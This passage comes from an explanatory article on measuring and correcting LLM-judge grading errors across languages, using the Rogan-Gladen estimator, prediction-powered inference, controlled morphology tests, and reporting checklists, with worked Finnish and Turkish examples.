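Because *n* counts only correct answers, a model that is right 70% of the time needs about 143 labelled answers to supply 100 correct ones, or 571 to supply 400. The smaller sample also contains 43 wrong answers. If the grader accepts one of them, *c* is 0.98, with an interval from about 0.88 to almost 1. (Near 0 or 1 the approximate formula fails, and an exact binomial interval is safer.)

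*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) checked its judge against human reviewers carefully, but on a small sample. The researchers chose the answers before the judging was finished, hid the judge's verdicts from the reviewers and locked the reviewers' marks before comparing the two. On one set of questions, the judge passed as many answers as the reviewers did in English and Korean, but 11.3 percentage points fewer in Chinese and 14 points fewer in Hindi. With only about 50 answers per language, these gaps are uncertain. If the judge and reviewers disagreed on a fifth of the Hindi answers, as they did overall, the true Hindi gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 points. The gaps also don't follow how much a language relies on word endings, since the judge matched the reviewers in Korean, which is agglutinative, but not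 in Chinese, which hardly inflects.

The check should also include answers for which the judge returns no usable verdict. In the same study, reviewers marked 32 of 41 such answers incorrect, so dropping them would remove mostly wrong answers.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for observed accuracy for the true accuracy *p* gives

p = (observed + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The strict Finnish grader in the earlier example had *s* = 0.80 and *c* = 0.97, and its published score was 56.9%. The corrected score is (0.569 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.539 / 0.77, or 70%, the accuracy the example started from. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

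The correction is only as good as the estimates of *s* and *c*. If *s* were really 0.72, the bottom of the interval from 100 correct answers, the true accuracy would be 78%, and if it were 0.88, the accuracy would be 63%. An error in *c* matters less here, since lowering it to 0.90 changes the result only to 67%. Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of uncertainty in one variance:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

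Here *o* is the observed score, *n* is the number of answers graded only by machine, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled sample. With 1,000 machine-graded answers and 143 labelled ones, the corrected Finnish score is 70%, plus or minus 8.4 points.

That is disappointing, because the 143 human marks alone give a margin of 7.5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than human votes alone, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

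Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the labels. It measures how far the grader's average differs from the human average on the labelled answers, then removes that difference from the machine score. If people accept 100 of the 143 Finnish answers and the grader accepts 81, the grader is 13.3 points too low, so 56.9% becomes 70.2%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

p = H + λ × (O − Oₗ)

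*H* is the share of labelled answers that people accept, *Oₗ* is the share of those same answers that the grader accepts, and *O* is the share of unlabelled answers that the grader accepts. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human marks. The best value depends on how closely the grader's marks track the human marks, and is about 0.6 in the example with 143 labels.

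Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than the inverted formula in large samples. Their variance formulas give these margins for the Finnish example:

| Method | 143 labels | 571 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±7.5 points | ±3.8 points |
| Inverted formula | ±8.4 points | ±5.4 points |
| PPI | ±6.7 points | ±4.3 points |
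| PPI++ | ±5.6 points | ±3.1 points |

With PPI++, the 143 labels give an estimate about as precise as 257 human marks used alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises collecting at least 30 labels for each condition being compared, and never fewer than 15. Thirty labels may be enough for a statistical test to work properly, but in the Finnish example they would leave a margin of error of almost 12 points.

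Comparing two languages combines the uncertainty in both scores. If *s* and *c* are both 0.97 for the English grader, the difference between the corrected English and Finnish scores has a margin of 6.7 points with 143 labels in each language and 4.0 points with 571. If the two sets of questions are translations, labelling the same questions in both languages can narrow the margin, because a question that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the other.

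A judge should be corrected even when it agrees closely with people. Chung and Freienthal recommend labelling about 100 items in the target language and calibrating the judge if its correlation with people is weak, but Arawjo's simulations suggest correcting it in every case. For marks on a scale, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge with little random error makes a small, steady bias look statistically significant. For verdicts of right and wrong, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 false findings could still occur in about 37% of tests, instead of the intended 5%.

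Developers should also avoid using the labelled answers to develop the judge. If they adjust the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes on those answers, it will look more accurate on them than it is on the rest.

### When the correction fails

The inverted formula becomes unreliable when *s* + *c* is close to 1, because the grader then accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The formula divides by a number near zero, which magnifies every error. In its human check, the embedding grader for Persian accepted all 57 correct answers and three of the four wrong ones, so *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.25. An error of 2 points in its observed score would become 8 points after correction. The estimate of *c* is also very unreliable because it is based on only four answers.

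It also fails when it applies one pair of error rates to every model but the grader's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on English biology questions that had known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points under two judges.

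| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Inverted formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison less accurate than no correction, and the intervals around the wrong estimates excluded zero. Separate rates brought the estimates closer to the truth, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied and the judges' error rates looked similar for both, the shared correction still produced a clear lead for Qwen.

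A developer therefore can't safely borrow *s* and *c* from English, or from another model's Finnish answers. Labelling 143 answers for each of ten models in ten languages takes 14,300 human marks. Reusing last year's labels would reduce that work, but PPI is biased if the new model gets a different share of questions right. Lee and colleagues show that the inverted formula still works after such a change if *s* and *c* stay the same, but Fiedler's biology result gives good reason to doubt that they will.

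Most versions of PPI also require researchers to choose the sample without looking at earlier labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next. Without such a method, a team shouldn't keep adding labels wherever results look interesting.

### A controlled test for word forms

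Error rates show how much a grader errs in Turkish, but they can't show whether endings are to blame. For that, researchers can hold a fact fixed and change one grammatical feature at a time. Suppose the reference answer is *Ali kitabı Ayşe'ye verdi*, "Ali gave the book to Ayşe":

| Answer | Meaning | Change | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitabı Ayşe'ye Ali verdi | Ali gave the book to Ayşe | word order | correct |
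| Ali'ye kitabı Ayşe verdi | Ayşe gave the book to Ali | case endings | wrong |
| Ali kitabı Ayşe'ye vermedi | Ali did not give the book to Ayşe | negation | wrong |
| Ali kitabı Fatma'ya verdi | Ali gave the book to Fatma | name | wrong |

The last row is a control. A judge that handles Turkish poorly in general may miss all three wrong answers. If it catches the changed name but accepts the changed endings, its problem is with grammar. If it also accepts "Ayşe gave the book to Ali" when the set is translated into English, the cause isn't Turkish morphology. The test would need a few hundred facts, and native speakers would have to confirm that the reordered sentences sound natural.

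Some verdicts change by chance, so each item should also go to the judge twice in identical form. To compare languages, Yin used McNemar's test, which uses only the items where the judge is right in one language and wrong in the other. Suppose a judge errs only in Turkish on 18 items and only in English on 5. A set of 23 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

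Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, ran a test of this kind on the judge's instructions instead of the answers. They wrote 12 criteria for conversations between a counsellor and a client, in Korean and English. Each criterion appeared as a positive statement and as a negated one with the same meaning, and also as a condition and as an equivalent exception. If a judge's verdict changes within either pair, at least one verdict must be wrong. These are the shares of pairs with changed verdicts on 144 specially written conversations:

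| Judge | Korean criteria (%) | English criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3 | 9.7 |

Five of the six judges were less consistent with Korean criteria. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but then decided that the counsellor had broken the rule against finishing without a summary. Someone reading the judge's explanation would miss such an error unless they also compared it with the verdict.

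It is less clear whether Korean grammar caused the difference. Claude wrote all the criteria, no person reviewed them before the test, and agreement between judges on negated items fell sharply in only 5 of the 12 criteria. A few awkward Korean sentences could explain much of the effect. Some of GPT-5.4 nano's changes were also random, since it was the least consistent judge when given the same request three times. It is still good practice to state criteria positively and to test any negated ones before relying on them.

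### What the alternatives cost

A developer can also change the benchmark or the judge so that fewer errors need correcting.

| Method | What it avoids | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask models for the dictionary form | most mismatched endings | loses information when the ending matters |
| Multiple choice | grading free text | tests recognition, and needs plausible wrong options |
| Translate answers into English before grading | a judge that reads the language poorly | translation errors and an extra step per answer |
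| Use several judges | one judge's individual mistakes | a fee for each judge, and shared mistakes remain |
| Tune a judge on the language | weak knowledge of the language | training data for every language |

Asking the model for the dictionary form takes the least work and suits questions about who or which, but not questions where the word's ending carries the answer. Models may also follow the instruction better in some languages than in others, which would create a new bias. Several teams in SemEval-2026 Task 7 restricted the form of their answers and did well, but their systems differed in so many other ways that we don't know how much the restriction helped.

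Multiple choice removes the grader's reading problem, but it changes what the test measures, as it did with the questions on Irish culture. If the question is a sentence with a gap, all the options need the ending that the gap requires, or a model can find the answer from the grammar.

The evidence on translating answers is mixed. Mehrabi and colleagues found that judges that translated a text into English before marking it had the lowest average correlation with human marks, 0.321. Judges told to act as expert evaluators for the task and language had the highest, 0.483. But the texts with human marks were translations and summaries, many of them already in English. Translation can also repair faults that the judge should mark down. In factual answers, such repairs may be harmless or even useful, so the result is weak evidence about translating those answers before marking.

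*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had Gemma 3 27B rate the same answers in their original languages and in English translation. The ratings were similar for languages with a good or moderate supply of text. However, the judge rated the English translations as more supportive of limiting rights, and gave them more extreme ratings. Without human marks, nobody can tell which set of ratings was better. A benchmark that translates its answers should at least translate all of them, and estimate *s* and *c* for translation and judging together.

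Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each reject 20% of correct answers independently, a majority vote rejects about 10%, but if they all reject the same answers, it still rejects 20%. Fu and Liu found that combining judges made verdicts more consistent across languages, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Choosing judges from different companies may not add much independence, since Han and Kim found that models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one. Arawjo demonstrates a case in which researchers combine several judges, check them against two human raters and still get a convincing but false result.

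*When Languages Disagree* (2026) tries a different kind of panel, in which one judge is given its own verdicts and reasons from parallel translations and asked to reconsider. Accuracy stayed between 61% and 65% as one of the settings varied, so the method doesn't remove the need for human labels.

Where training data exists, tuning the judge gives the best results. In the Spanish and Basque study, it nearly closed a small judge's gap in Basque. The survey by Doğruöz and colleagues describes similar work by Doddapaneni and colleagues on Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. Their tuned judges, with 8 billion parameters, typically beat much larger untuned ones, and a separate judge for each language did better than one trained on all six. Correlation with human marks still ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, so a tuned judge needs checking in each language. The tuned judges also agreed more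 closely with GPT-4o's marks when the reference answer was in English rather than the task's language. This is easy to test, but closer agreement with GPT-4o doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

### What to report

In their checklist, Doğruöz and colleagues ask researchers to state which languages they did and didn't validate the judge in, have people evaluate at least part of the data in each language, and give a confidence estimate for each. They also ask researchers to report the annotators' language skills, results from more than one judge, and whether a simpler metric would have worked as well.

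A paper could meet all these requirements by reporting a high correlation in every language and still miss a judge that takes ten points off every Finnish answer. Fiedler's checklist addresses this by including *s*, *c* and *s* + *c* − 1 with intervals, the difference in *s* + *c* − 1 between the models compared, and whether the models share error rates. In the Finnish example, a usable report would give the score as graded (56.9%), the score after PPI++ (70%, with an interval from 64% to 76%), the two error rates and the number of labelled answers, alongside the same figures for English.
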